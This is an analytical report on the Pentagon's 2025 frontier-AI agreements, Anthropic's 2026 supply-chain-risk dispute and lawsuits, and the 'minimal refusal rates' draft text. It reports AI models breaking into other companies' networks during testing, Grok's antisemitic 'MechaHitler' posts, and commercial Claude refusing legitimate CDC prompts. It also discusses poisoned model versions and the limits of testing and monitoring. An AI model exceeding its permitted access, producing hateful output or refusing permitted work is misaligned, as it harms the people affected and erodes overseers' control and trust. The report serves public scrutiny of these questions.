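The department can pay up to $200 million under each agreement. It committed about 1 percent of that at signing, and anything more depended on its later decisions. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the procurement record for OpenAI's agreement, lists an initial obligation of $1,999,998. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same amount for Anthropic.

When OpenAI won its award, the department expected the work to finish by July 2026. By the end of March 2026, the department had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its obligation by one dollar. The procurement record therefore does not support the contrast that Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) drew between OpenAI's short schedule and other large Pentagon technology contracts, which often spread a headline figure over many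 years and guarantee only a small part of it. According to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, OpenAI had earned more from a $3.5 million contract to train US Cyber Command on AI platforms than from this agreement.

The ceiling still had value for the companies because it let officials add work without choosing a supplier again. The chance of a follow-on production award without a new competition was more valuable. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects* confirmed that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". Each of the four agreements could therefore be worth far more than $2 million, and possibly more than $200 million.

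A high ceiling also triggers some oversight. Agreements this large probably needed a clause giving GAO access to the companies' records, unless an exception for newcomers applied. The head of the contracting activity would also have had to approve any agreement that the department expected to cost more than $100 million. But CDAO was its own contracting activity here, so the approval presumably came from within the office that wanted the technology.

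### How CDAO chose the companies

CDAO (2025) announced the awards to "leading U.S. frontier AI companies" but did not explain how it chose them. It said it had used its own authority to buy, and presented this as proof that defense purchasing could keep up with the technology.

The procurement records for OpenAI and Anthropic list the agreements as "competed" through a "program solicitation", but they give the number of bidders as "not applicable" and link to no solicitation. They don't show which notice the companies answered, who else applied or what criteria CDAO used. The missing number may only reflect how the database handles other transactions, so it is weak evidence that competition was limited. The "competed" label matters more, because a later production award without competition would depend on the original agreement having been competed.

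Both records also list significant participation by a nontraditional defense contractor and no outside funding. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements therefore qualified the same way most prototype agreements do, without requiring the companies to share the cost.

There is a reasonable case for choosing these four. Few US companies were building models of this class, and an open contest might have produced much the same list. By signing with several rivals, CDAO could also compare their products and avoid depending on one of them. Reuters' *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting* (2025) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the department in May, before any of the awards, to keep its AI contracting competitive and avoid consolidation, which can raise prices and concentrate risk. Choosing four suppliers instead of one partly met that request,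 but smaller developers would still need to know how to apply.

### xAI's selection and Elon Musk's government role

xAI was the least expected choice. A former Pentagon contracting official said that its award "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). Warren also cited reports that the department had not considered xAI for such work before March 2025, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025) records.

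In March 2025 Musk was still a special government employee, a temporary official who can keep outside business interests. He led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Warren wrote that the post gave him access to sensitive contracting, national security and personnel data. Reuters had reported in May that DOGE was expanding its use of Grok inside the government, possibly in breach of conflict-of-interest law. That law generally bars officials, including temporary ones, from taking part in government decisions that affect their own finances. A breach in the xAI award would therefore depend on whether Musk took part in the decision, and no public evidence shows that he did.

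Some circumstances make favoritism less likely. Musk had left DOGE by the time CDAO announced the award, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* noted that he had recently fallen out with President Trump. xAI was also one of the few US developers of frontier models, which gave CDAO an ordinary reason to include it. But the decision may have begun in March, before the summer quarrel, so the quarrel is weak evidence against favoritism. xAI also still had connections in Washington. Fortune (2025) reported that Katie Miller, an ally of Musk's and the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had gone to work for the company.

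Grok's output raised separate doubts about the award to xAI. Days before the award, the chatbot had praised Adolf Hitler on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". In September Warren gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth two weeks to answer questions about the agreement. She asked whether officials had discussed it with Musk while he was in government, whether DOGE had reviewed it and how xAI's terms differed from those of the other three companies. She also asked what work xAI would do, how the department would use Grok and who would be accountable for any failures.

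For its article *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon and xAI about the letter. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department replies directly to members of Congress who write to it, and xAI did not respond. Warren did not mention any reply when she wrote again in March 2026, after press reports that the department would allow Grok on classified systems.

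In the second letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a Wall Street Journal report that the National Security Agency had reviewed Grok and found security concerns that did not apply to other models (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The same newspaper had reported that the department's chief of responsible AI circulated memos about Grok's safety and stepped down partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Warren asked for the agreement on classified use, any communications with Musk about it, and an account of any testing the department had done. If the report about the National Security Agency is right, at least one government body examined Grok independently. It is unclear whether CDAO saw the results or acted on them.

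xAI's agreement is hard to find in the procurement data. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, the next record in the series after Anthropic's, lists a San Francisco company, AIQ Phase LLC, with the same start date, ceiling and initial obligation as Anthropic's record. CDAO announced only four awards, so this may well be xAI's agreement under another corporate name, but the record doesn't mention xAI, so a search for that name would miss it.

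### What the agreements bought

Most of what the public knows about the agreements' terms comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept, a news outlet, sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments, which it described in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The outlet disclosed in its coverage that it has a separate copyright suit against OpenAI.

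The companies agreed to supply their best large language models and to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That wording could cover almost anything a military does. In 2025, OpenAI's spokesperson described the applications as "yet to be determined". CDAO was mainly interested in AI agents and listed warfighting, intelligence and office systems as places to use them.

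Each company described its part in more detail. Anthropic planned to build working prototypes by fine-tuning models (training finished models further) on defense data. Google offered its specialized AI chips, software for building agents, and data centers in the continental United States. OpenAI stressed cyber defense and administrative work, such as improving health care for military families and making purchasing data easier to use.

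The agreements emphasize military uses more than OpenAI's announcement did. All four describe future work to refine frontier models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the companies' engineers were working closely with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The passages The Intercept quotes from the 2025 agreements do not mention targeting, so this is her inference about where the work leads, but the references to warfighting and autonomous systems make it plausible. OpenAI said in 2025 that its policies prohibited using its services to develop or use weapons.

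A section on information sharing, which appears in all four agreements, goes well beyond a software purchase. The department could give the companies three kinds of sensitive material:

- benchmark datasets built around military uses of AI
- briefings on military operations and threats, to guide what the companies develop and release
- the department's plans and strategies for adopting AI in the future

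In return, the companies would report on how well their models performed, present case studies, forecast where the technology was heading, and comment on the department's strategy for frontier AI. Their engineers and policy experts would join officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google would also teach seminars on responsible AI and brief the department on how adversaries use AI.

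Much of this exchange makes sense for a technology that changes every few months. Officials planning purchases two years ahead need some idea of what will be on sale by then. Engineers who have never seen a military planning staff at work are unlikely to build a good tool for one, and a company that reads only public documents about the military would probably spend much of a two-year prototype learning things it could have learned in a few briefings.

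### Suppliers as advisers

The same exchange creates conflicts of interest that are easier to see than those in Scale's case. A company that advises the Pentagon on adopting frontier AI has a reason to recommend more of it, and may learn about future purchases before its competitors do. All four companies received the same kind of access, so none necessarily gained an edge over the other three, but they could all gain one over a firm outside the group.

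Federally funded research centers also see sensitive plans and give strategic advice, but they must follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The four AI companies took on part of that advisory role while remaining free to sell to the department. Any limit on how they use the department's plans would have to be negotiated into the text of their prototype agreements. The Intercept does not report such a limit, though one could be in a passage the government redacted.

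Competition among the four companies gives officials some protection against exaggerated claims. If Google overstates what its agents can do, Anthropic has a strong incentive to point it out. But competition does little to correct an error that favors all four. None of them is likely to tell the Pentagon that an older, cheaper kind of software would do a job better than a frontier model, or that a job should wait until the technology is more reliable, so the department needs to get that advice from someone who isn't selling the technology.

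Warren also wrote in 2025 that she saw no sign that xAI's agreement limited Musk's ability to collect and use national security information, or information about his competitors. She feared that this advantage could make it hard for the government to change suppliers later. The same concern applies to the other three companies, since the department could share its plans with all of them.

A company that receives the benchmark datasets can use them to improve its model on military tasks, which is presumably why the department would share them. But training on the questions would inflate the model's scores, a risk that Scale's benchmark work also raised. If the department wanted to use benchmarks to decide what to buy, it would have to withhold other questions for testing.

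### Should suppliers forecast their own risks?

The agreements also called for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would predict dangers that their future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. She told The Intercept that this part of the deal creates a conflict of interest because it relies on companies to report the risks of their own products. She also called it a "subversion of democratic processes" for AI companies to decide which risks are acceptable in matters of life and death.

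Khlaaf argues that the companies' forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. If she is right about this pattern, officials would hear a lot about risks that are also reasons to buy more AI, such as an arms race, and too little about flaws that are reasons to buy less, such as false information in a model's intelligence summaries. The forecasts given to the Pentagon are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they fit it.

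The agreements briefly make the opposite argument. They credit the companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of models, and suggest that their forecasts could help the department avoid strategic surprise. This is a strong argument, because a developer knows what it is training, what its unreleased models can already do and which safeguards have failed in its own tests. An outside expert would have to guess at most of that. If the department refused to hear from developers until they released a model, it would lose months of warning.

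Khlaaf also points to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. She takes this as a reason to doubt that the companies are fit to design safeguards. The disclosures are evidence of poor control, but they also show that developers sometimes report embarrassing facts about their own products.

Her objection is strongest against letting a supplier decide whether its model is safe enough for a given military use. The passages The Intercept quotes call for forecasts and exercises but do not give the supplier that decision. A forecast from a biased source can still be useful if someone else tests the claims that matter. So the strength of her objection depends on what testing the department did itself.

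CDAO has said little about what it did before the awards to establish that the models could be trusted. DefenseScoop asked the office about this in 2025 for *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. A defense official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks as part of the prototype work and manage risk throughout, but would not say more.

It is defensible to sign a prototype agreement before testing whether the model is useful, because the point of a prototype is to find that out. But Khlaaf argues that experiments carry risks of their own. If the military fine-tunes a model on sensitive data, for example, an attacker may be able to extract some of that data through the model's answers. Anthropic plans to fine-tune prototypes on defense data, so this concern is more than theoretical. At the very least, security testing has to come before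 anyone puts sensitive data into a model.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first central AI office, does not object to officials experimenting with the models, but he thinks they need to be confident in a model before using it in operations. He thinks this confidence should come from both the companies' test results and the government's own tests.

Shanahan's approach would work only if the government's tests covered what the companies' tests leave out. When DefenseScoop asked Anthropic about testing with or for the department, the company gave no details. It pointed to an international certification for managing AI responsibly and to public rankings on which its models did well at resisting manipulation and avoiding false statements. This evidence is relevant, but it doesn't show how often Claude makes a serious mistake when an analyst asks it to compare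 two conflicting intelligence reports. Measuring that would require realistic military tasks, questions the company had never seen, and people who can recognize a good answer. The tester's income should not depend on the result, and someone with authority over the system would have to be willing to delay it if the result was bad.

One round of testing would also not be enough. Khlaaf attributes Grok's antisemitic posts to a change xAI made to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. A company can make such a change in minutes, and the results of a months-long test could then no longer apply. The department would need to either control updates or be able to repeat the important tests after each one.

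Access to the models may be the hardest term to negotiate. Shanahan said it would be "a big deal" if the companies had given the government their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. With the weights, government testers could run and modify a model on their own machines and check that the version they tested was the version in use. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. Leading developers treat weights as their most valuable secret, and a stolen copy could let an adversary run the model without any of the company's safeguards, so companies have both commercial and security reasons to refuse. Testers can still learn a good deal by prompting a model through its ordinary interface, but then they depend on the company to tell them what has changed.

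### What the public could learn, and when

Other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending website. According to Poulson, officials had also begun to restrict anonymous access to the procurement database that does list them, and by early 2026 the main site was sending users to one that requires an account. In September 2025 DefenseScoop reported that no contracting records for the four deals had appeared online. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic and AIQ Phase have a last-modified date in August 2025, so officials had probably filed the records by then, but the date does not show when the public could first see them.

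For more than a year, people outside the government had to rely on press statements and a few lines of contract data. These sources showed who had won, the ceiling, the initial obligation and the general purpose, but not that the companies would advise on Pentagon strategy in such detail or that the department could give them its plans and benchmark data. Anthropic was the most forthcoming of the four companies on these points, announcing in 2025 that it would use its own risk forecasting to help the department anticipate misuse of AI.

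The Intercept published its findings about 14 months after the July signings. By then, the original completion date for OpenAI's project had passed, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to put their models on classified networks. The easiest time to change the terms by arguing that suppliers should not advise on strategy had also passed.

Even then, the government withheld a lot. It redacted the descriptions of new work added in later amendments, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of an amendment that OpenAI signed in February 2026. Some redactions are easy to justify, since a full list of the military's AI projects would help an adversary and a company's technical methods may be worth stealing. It is harder to justify withholding who was responsible for testing, or whether the suppliers had to disclose conflicts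 of interest.

The department has been just as guarded about smaller and less sensitive AI work. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* describes a request for records of a $109,490 payment by the Air Force Research Laboratory to Ask Sage. The company's software also runs an Army service through which CDAO was offering language models to military staff. The work was unclassified, but the laboratory released many pages completely blacked out. In July 2026 the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to reject a Pentagon proposal that would exempt "controlled unclassified information", a broad category of sensitive material, from the Freedom of Information Act.

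Secrecy matters more here than it would for a purchase of trucks, because contracts are setting some rules that would normally be made by law. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls this "regulation by contract". She says that deals between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, and doubts that they are well suited to questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The public may never see the agreement that sets the limits on an AI system, whereas voters can read a statute before deciding whether to re-elect the legislators who passed it.

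### Why a missing clause proves little

Protections missing from the released pages may still exist. The Intercept notes, for example, that none of the documents it received for Google or xAI has a section on system oversight like the one in OpenAI's amendment. But that amendment covered OpenAI's move onto classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents for the other companies. Google and xAI may have agreed to a similar section in documents the government had not yet released. An oversight duty could also be under a different heading, behind a redaction, or in a company policy that the agreement incorporates by reference.

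It is also unclear which documents are final. The Intercept had asked the department for signed agreements and told it to leave out drafts. One of the files it received, a version of OpenAI's agreement, included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not final. The lawyer promised to provide the correct one but gave no date. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it.

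The episode shows that it is risky to treat any single page in the release as a binding term, whether it makes the company look good or bad. The companies' own statements about their agreements call for the same caution. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. That may be accurate, but OpenAI did not provide the full agreement when the outlet asked for it. Settling the question would require the complete signed text, with every amendment and attachment. The department could give that to a congressional committee without making it public, and GAO could also request it.

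## The 2026 dispute over limits on military use of AI models

The prototype agreements of summer 2025 did not settle much of what the military could do with the companies' models. When the Department of Defense tried to expand its use of Claude, Anthropic refused to drop two limits. In March 2026 the department excluded the company as a supply-chain risk, and it signed with Anthropic's competitors instead. Anthropic sued in two courts and has had opposite results so far. The lawsuits have also revealed how the military tests a frontier model and how little the supplier can see afterward.

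### How a supplier's limits get into an agreement

The parties to an other transaction agreement can include almost any lawful term, such as the supplier's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. After signing, neither side can normally change the agreement alone. The company can refuse an amendment, and the department can decline to expand the work and buy elsewhere.

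The FAR would not necessarily have prevented the dispute. A standard clause in many ordinary contracts lets the government order changes within the general scope of the work and settle the price afterward, but changes to a contract for commercial products generally need both sides' consent. Anthropic could therefore probably have kept its limits in a FAR sale of Claude too. When agreements are negotiated, each company can end up with different limits, and commanders have to know which limits apply to each model.

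The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of partner companies that had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 that policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were in place when the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

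### The "any lawful use" policy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy meant to counter limits like these. Under the strategy, the department took "responsible AI" to mean AI with no ideological "tuning" and no usage restrictions beyond those in law, according to Lee, Barna and colleagues in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract through which the department buys AI services, according to McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field*.

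With a single rule, staff can switch models without checking whether the new supplier forbids the task, and a company can't tighten its policy halfway through a campaign. But the rule also reduces agreements officers' freedom to fit the terms to the product, and that freedom is a large part of the case for other transactions.

"Any lawful use" allows the military to use a model in ways that are legal, or that government lawyers consider legal, even if the supplier considers them dangerous. It does not permit the military to break the law.

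### Anthropic's two limits

The talks began in fall 2025, when the department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform that gives staff access to AI models. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Intercept describes the failed amendment as a deal to put Claude on classified networks. This was probably the same negotiation, since the department planned to run GenAI.mil at all classification levels.

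Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one without the limits.

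Michael later said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, an officer would understandably not want to depend on calling the company during an attack.

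### From the failed amendment to the designation

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers military systems and the second that the military can't do without it.

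Amodei refused publicly on February 26. A person familiar with the talks said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) that the department had by then offered terms that included some of Anthropic's wording. But Anthropic thought the department could still set the limits aside whenever it considered that necessary.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies like the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute.

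The formal justification came afterward, in a four-page memo by Michael dated March 2. Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and that the risk had grown as the company took the dispute to the press. On March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

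Michael had a conflict of interest of his own, because he was negotiating with Anthropic while assessing the risk it posed. The department's rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganizations had moved the job to his office, but he did not say that anyone had changed the rule. Following the rule would have been a useful safeguard, because a negotiator has a reason to see a stubborn counterpart as a threat.

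### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | March 26: judge blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: court refused to suspend the designation |
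| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2-1 |
| Next step | Lin said a permanent injunction would follow in a separate order | October 13: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Congress wrote section 3252 for the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that the section covers covert acts, not an open argument over contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not made a reasoned decision about milder measures, that Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, and that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

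By the time Lin ruled, the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company.

The case produced an unusually clear description of how the military tests AI models. Before the department approves a new Claude model, the department's testers and outside cloud providers give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. This account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government relied on it and did not dispute it. The account does not show how well Claude did or whether the tests would expose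 a hidden flaw planted deliberately.

Section 4713, part of a 2018 procurement security law, refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which is broader than "an adversary". In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk and identified the company's refusal of the department's terms as the impetus for it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges did not want to manage how the military gets AI during a war, and they considered the financial harm to one company "relatively contained".

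In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covers. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

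At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable, and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of the models the department has since bought from Anthropic's competitors. A buyer that cannot inspect a product must trust the seller, so the case for excluding only Anthropic depends on whether the department had good reason to distrust it.

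In its October petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, criticized the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk. The petition was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

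In the California case that Anthropic won, the judge overturned only the designation under section 3252, although some press reports don't make that distinction. The designation under section 4713 remains in force, so the department can still keep Claude out of its systems.

### OpenAI's agreement and its March revision

OpenAI signed an amendment for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It announced that the military would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sounded much like the ones the department had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

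The contract's wording partly explains the difference. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which were the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, an executive order and the department's own directives. On weapons, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "human responsibility for the use of force". Bloomberg noted that this was close to existing Pentagon policy and less restrictive than Anthropic's ban.

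After a public backlash, Altman asked Michael to rework the deal. Axios' *Scoop* published the new text on March 2, before anyone had formally signed it. The new text said the military must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also covered data the government buys from commercial brokers, such as location and web browsing records. The original had mentioned only "private information". Altman added that intelligence agencies like the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

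Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, welcomed the exclusion of intelligence agencies but doubted how much surveillance the rest of the new text would prevent. The text bars "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, while the government usually describes the data it gathers on Americans in bulk as incidental. He gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of those users were Americans, the purchase would have covered nearly a million Americans without "deliberately" tracking any of them. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, so it could argue that using AI to search data it already holds is not surveillance.

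### The "minimal refusal rates" text

The Intercept's lawsuit over the 2025 agreements also revealed a version of an earlier OpenAI amendment, P00003. Under that version, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Developers train models to refuse some requests. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes.

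It is unclear whether this text was ever binding. A separate document shows that both sides signed some version of P00003 on February 6. None of the files The Intercept received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this version was the signed one but soon withdrew the confirmation.

OpenAI denies agreeing to the wording and says the department removed it from a draft after the company objected. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". This denial is narrower, since an earlier contract could have contained the phrase. OpenAI's version is plausible, but neither side has released the signed text that would prove it. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted everything under it.

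The draft was rejected, but it is still evidence of what the department wanted. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means a model with few or no safeguards. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model that won't discuss weapons would be useless for much legitimate military work. The draft wording is a problem because it calls for as few refusals as possible without specifying which ones should remain.

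### Seven companies on classified networks

On May 1 the department announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. The department said it would deploy the technology for "lawful operational use" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). That phrase closely follows Hegseth's January policy, but it does not show whether any company kept narrower limits in its agreement.

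With seven suppliers, the department can more easily do without one that refuses its terms, so each supplier has less power to insist on limits. The stakes are large because more than 1.3 million people in the department used GenAI.mil in its first five months.

Michael said the same day that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, but he called Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber abilities, "a separate national security moment". White House officials had met Amodei in April to discuss working together on it, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin later cited these contacts as a reason to doubt that the government feared sabotage.

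### Who should decide

The first argument for government control is accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but the public can't vote out the head of an AI company. If each company sets its own limits, the military's rules will vary by company and could change when investors or staff object. The danger is greatest once a model is part of daily operations, because a commander who may have only minutes to act can't wait the months it may take to replace it.

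AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Khlaaf, who distrusts the AI companies for very different reasons, also worries about private corporations making decisions in war that should belong to the state.

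The case for the supplier is that it knows where its product fails and should not have to sell it for a job the product can't do safely. An engineer who knows that a part cracks in the cold should refuse to supply it for Arctic use, even if the buyer is a government and the use is legal. Anthropic stated its limits in advance and offered to help the department move off its product. If the government can punish a company for setting limits this way, other suppliers will have a reason to keep quiet about their products' weaknesses. Thirty-eight people who work on AI similarly warned Lin that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

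The government can decide what the military does and still let companies refuse to take part, provided it can buy elsewhere. This is harder when the military already depends on a company's product. Requiring the supplier to give long notice and keep the old model running during that period would protect operations better than punishing the supplier after talks collapse.

Anthropic's argument is also stronger on weapons than on surveillance. The weapons limit rests on a technical question, whether Claude can identify a target reliably, and good enough test results would remove the reason for it. An AI developer has no special authority over whether the government should use AI to build profiles of Americans from data it can legally buy, which is mostly a political question. Anthropic's best reply is that the law has not caught up with the technology, so a supplier's refusal may be the only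 check for now. That is a good argument for a statute, which would also bind companies willing to sell.

### Four ways to limit use

A limit works only if someone can detect a breach and respond to it. The main methods in this dispute differ greatly in how well they make detection and response possible.

| Method | Example | Who can detect a breach | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual ban | Anthropic's usage policy | The department, or a contractor that can see how staff use the model | A legal claim, or refusal to supply the next model |
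| Reference to existing law | OpenAI's surveillance terms | Government lawyers, inspectors general and Congress; a court, if someone can bring a case | Whatever the law already provides, plus a contract claim if the use was illegal |
| Technical safeguards run by the supplier | The control OpenAI says it keeps over its models | The supplier, if it can see requests or logs | Block the request or suspend access, if the agreement allows it |
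| Supplier engineers on site | OpenAI's staff with security clearances | The engineers, for work they are allowed to see | Complain to officials or their employer, which could withdraw support |

Even a clear contractual ban can be very hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores Claude Gov gave them, and the scoring feature could not block anything. The company also could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. Its strongest leverage was over the next model, since the department has to replace the old one completely to get an upgrade.

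A contract clause that refers to existing law gives the supplier grounds to object to illegal use, but adds little protection against uses that the government considers legal. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never publicly explained why buying Americans' data in bulk is constitutional, and no independent court has ruled on it. A supplier that disagreed with the government's view would have trouble showing a breach of contract.

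**Technical safeguards** can stop a use before it does harm. OpenAI said it would keep control over safety through the way it deploys its models, which would run only on cloud networks. Cloud systems are easier to cut off than models on equipment in the field. Michael called a similar power an unacceptable risk when he thought Anthropic had it. The extent of OpenAI's control is unknown because the government redacted the whole section on system oversight. Training a model to refuse certain requests can also be a safeguard, and it works without the supplier monitoring use, which is one reason the "minimal refusal rates" text matters.

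**Engineers on site** may see misuse that nobody would report to the company. OpenAI's amendment allows its staff to work at combatant commands and in theaters of operation. But their main job is to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules may prevent them from telling OpenAI what they see. They would also know that when an Anthropic executive asked another military supplier about Claude's use in an operation, Michael cited the question as evidence against Anthropic, even though Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

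All four methods rely mainly on the buyer or the seller to find a breach. An inspector general with access to usage logs could check compliance without giving the seller a say in operations. The public parts of these agreements don't show whether any of them provides for such checks.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, the first day of the Iran war, a US airstrike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Claude was still in use because the phase-out had just begun. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in the school strike, he said he did not know.

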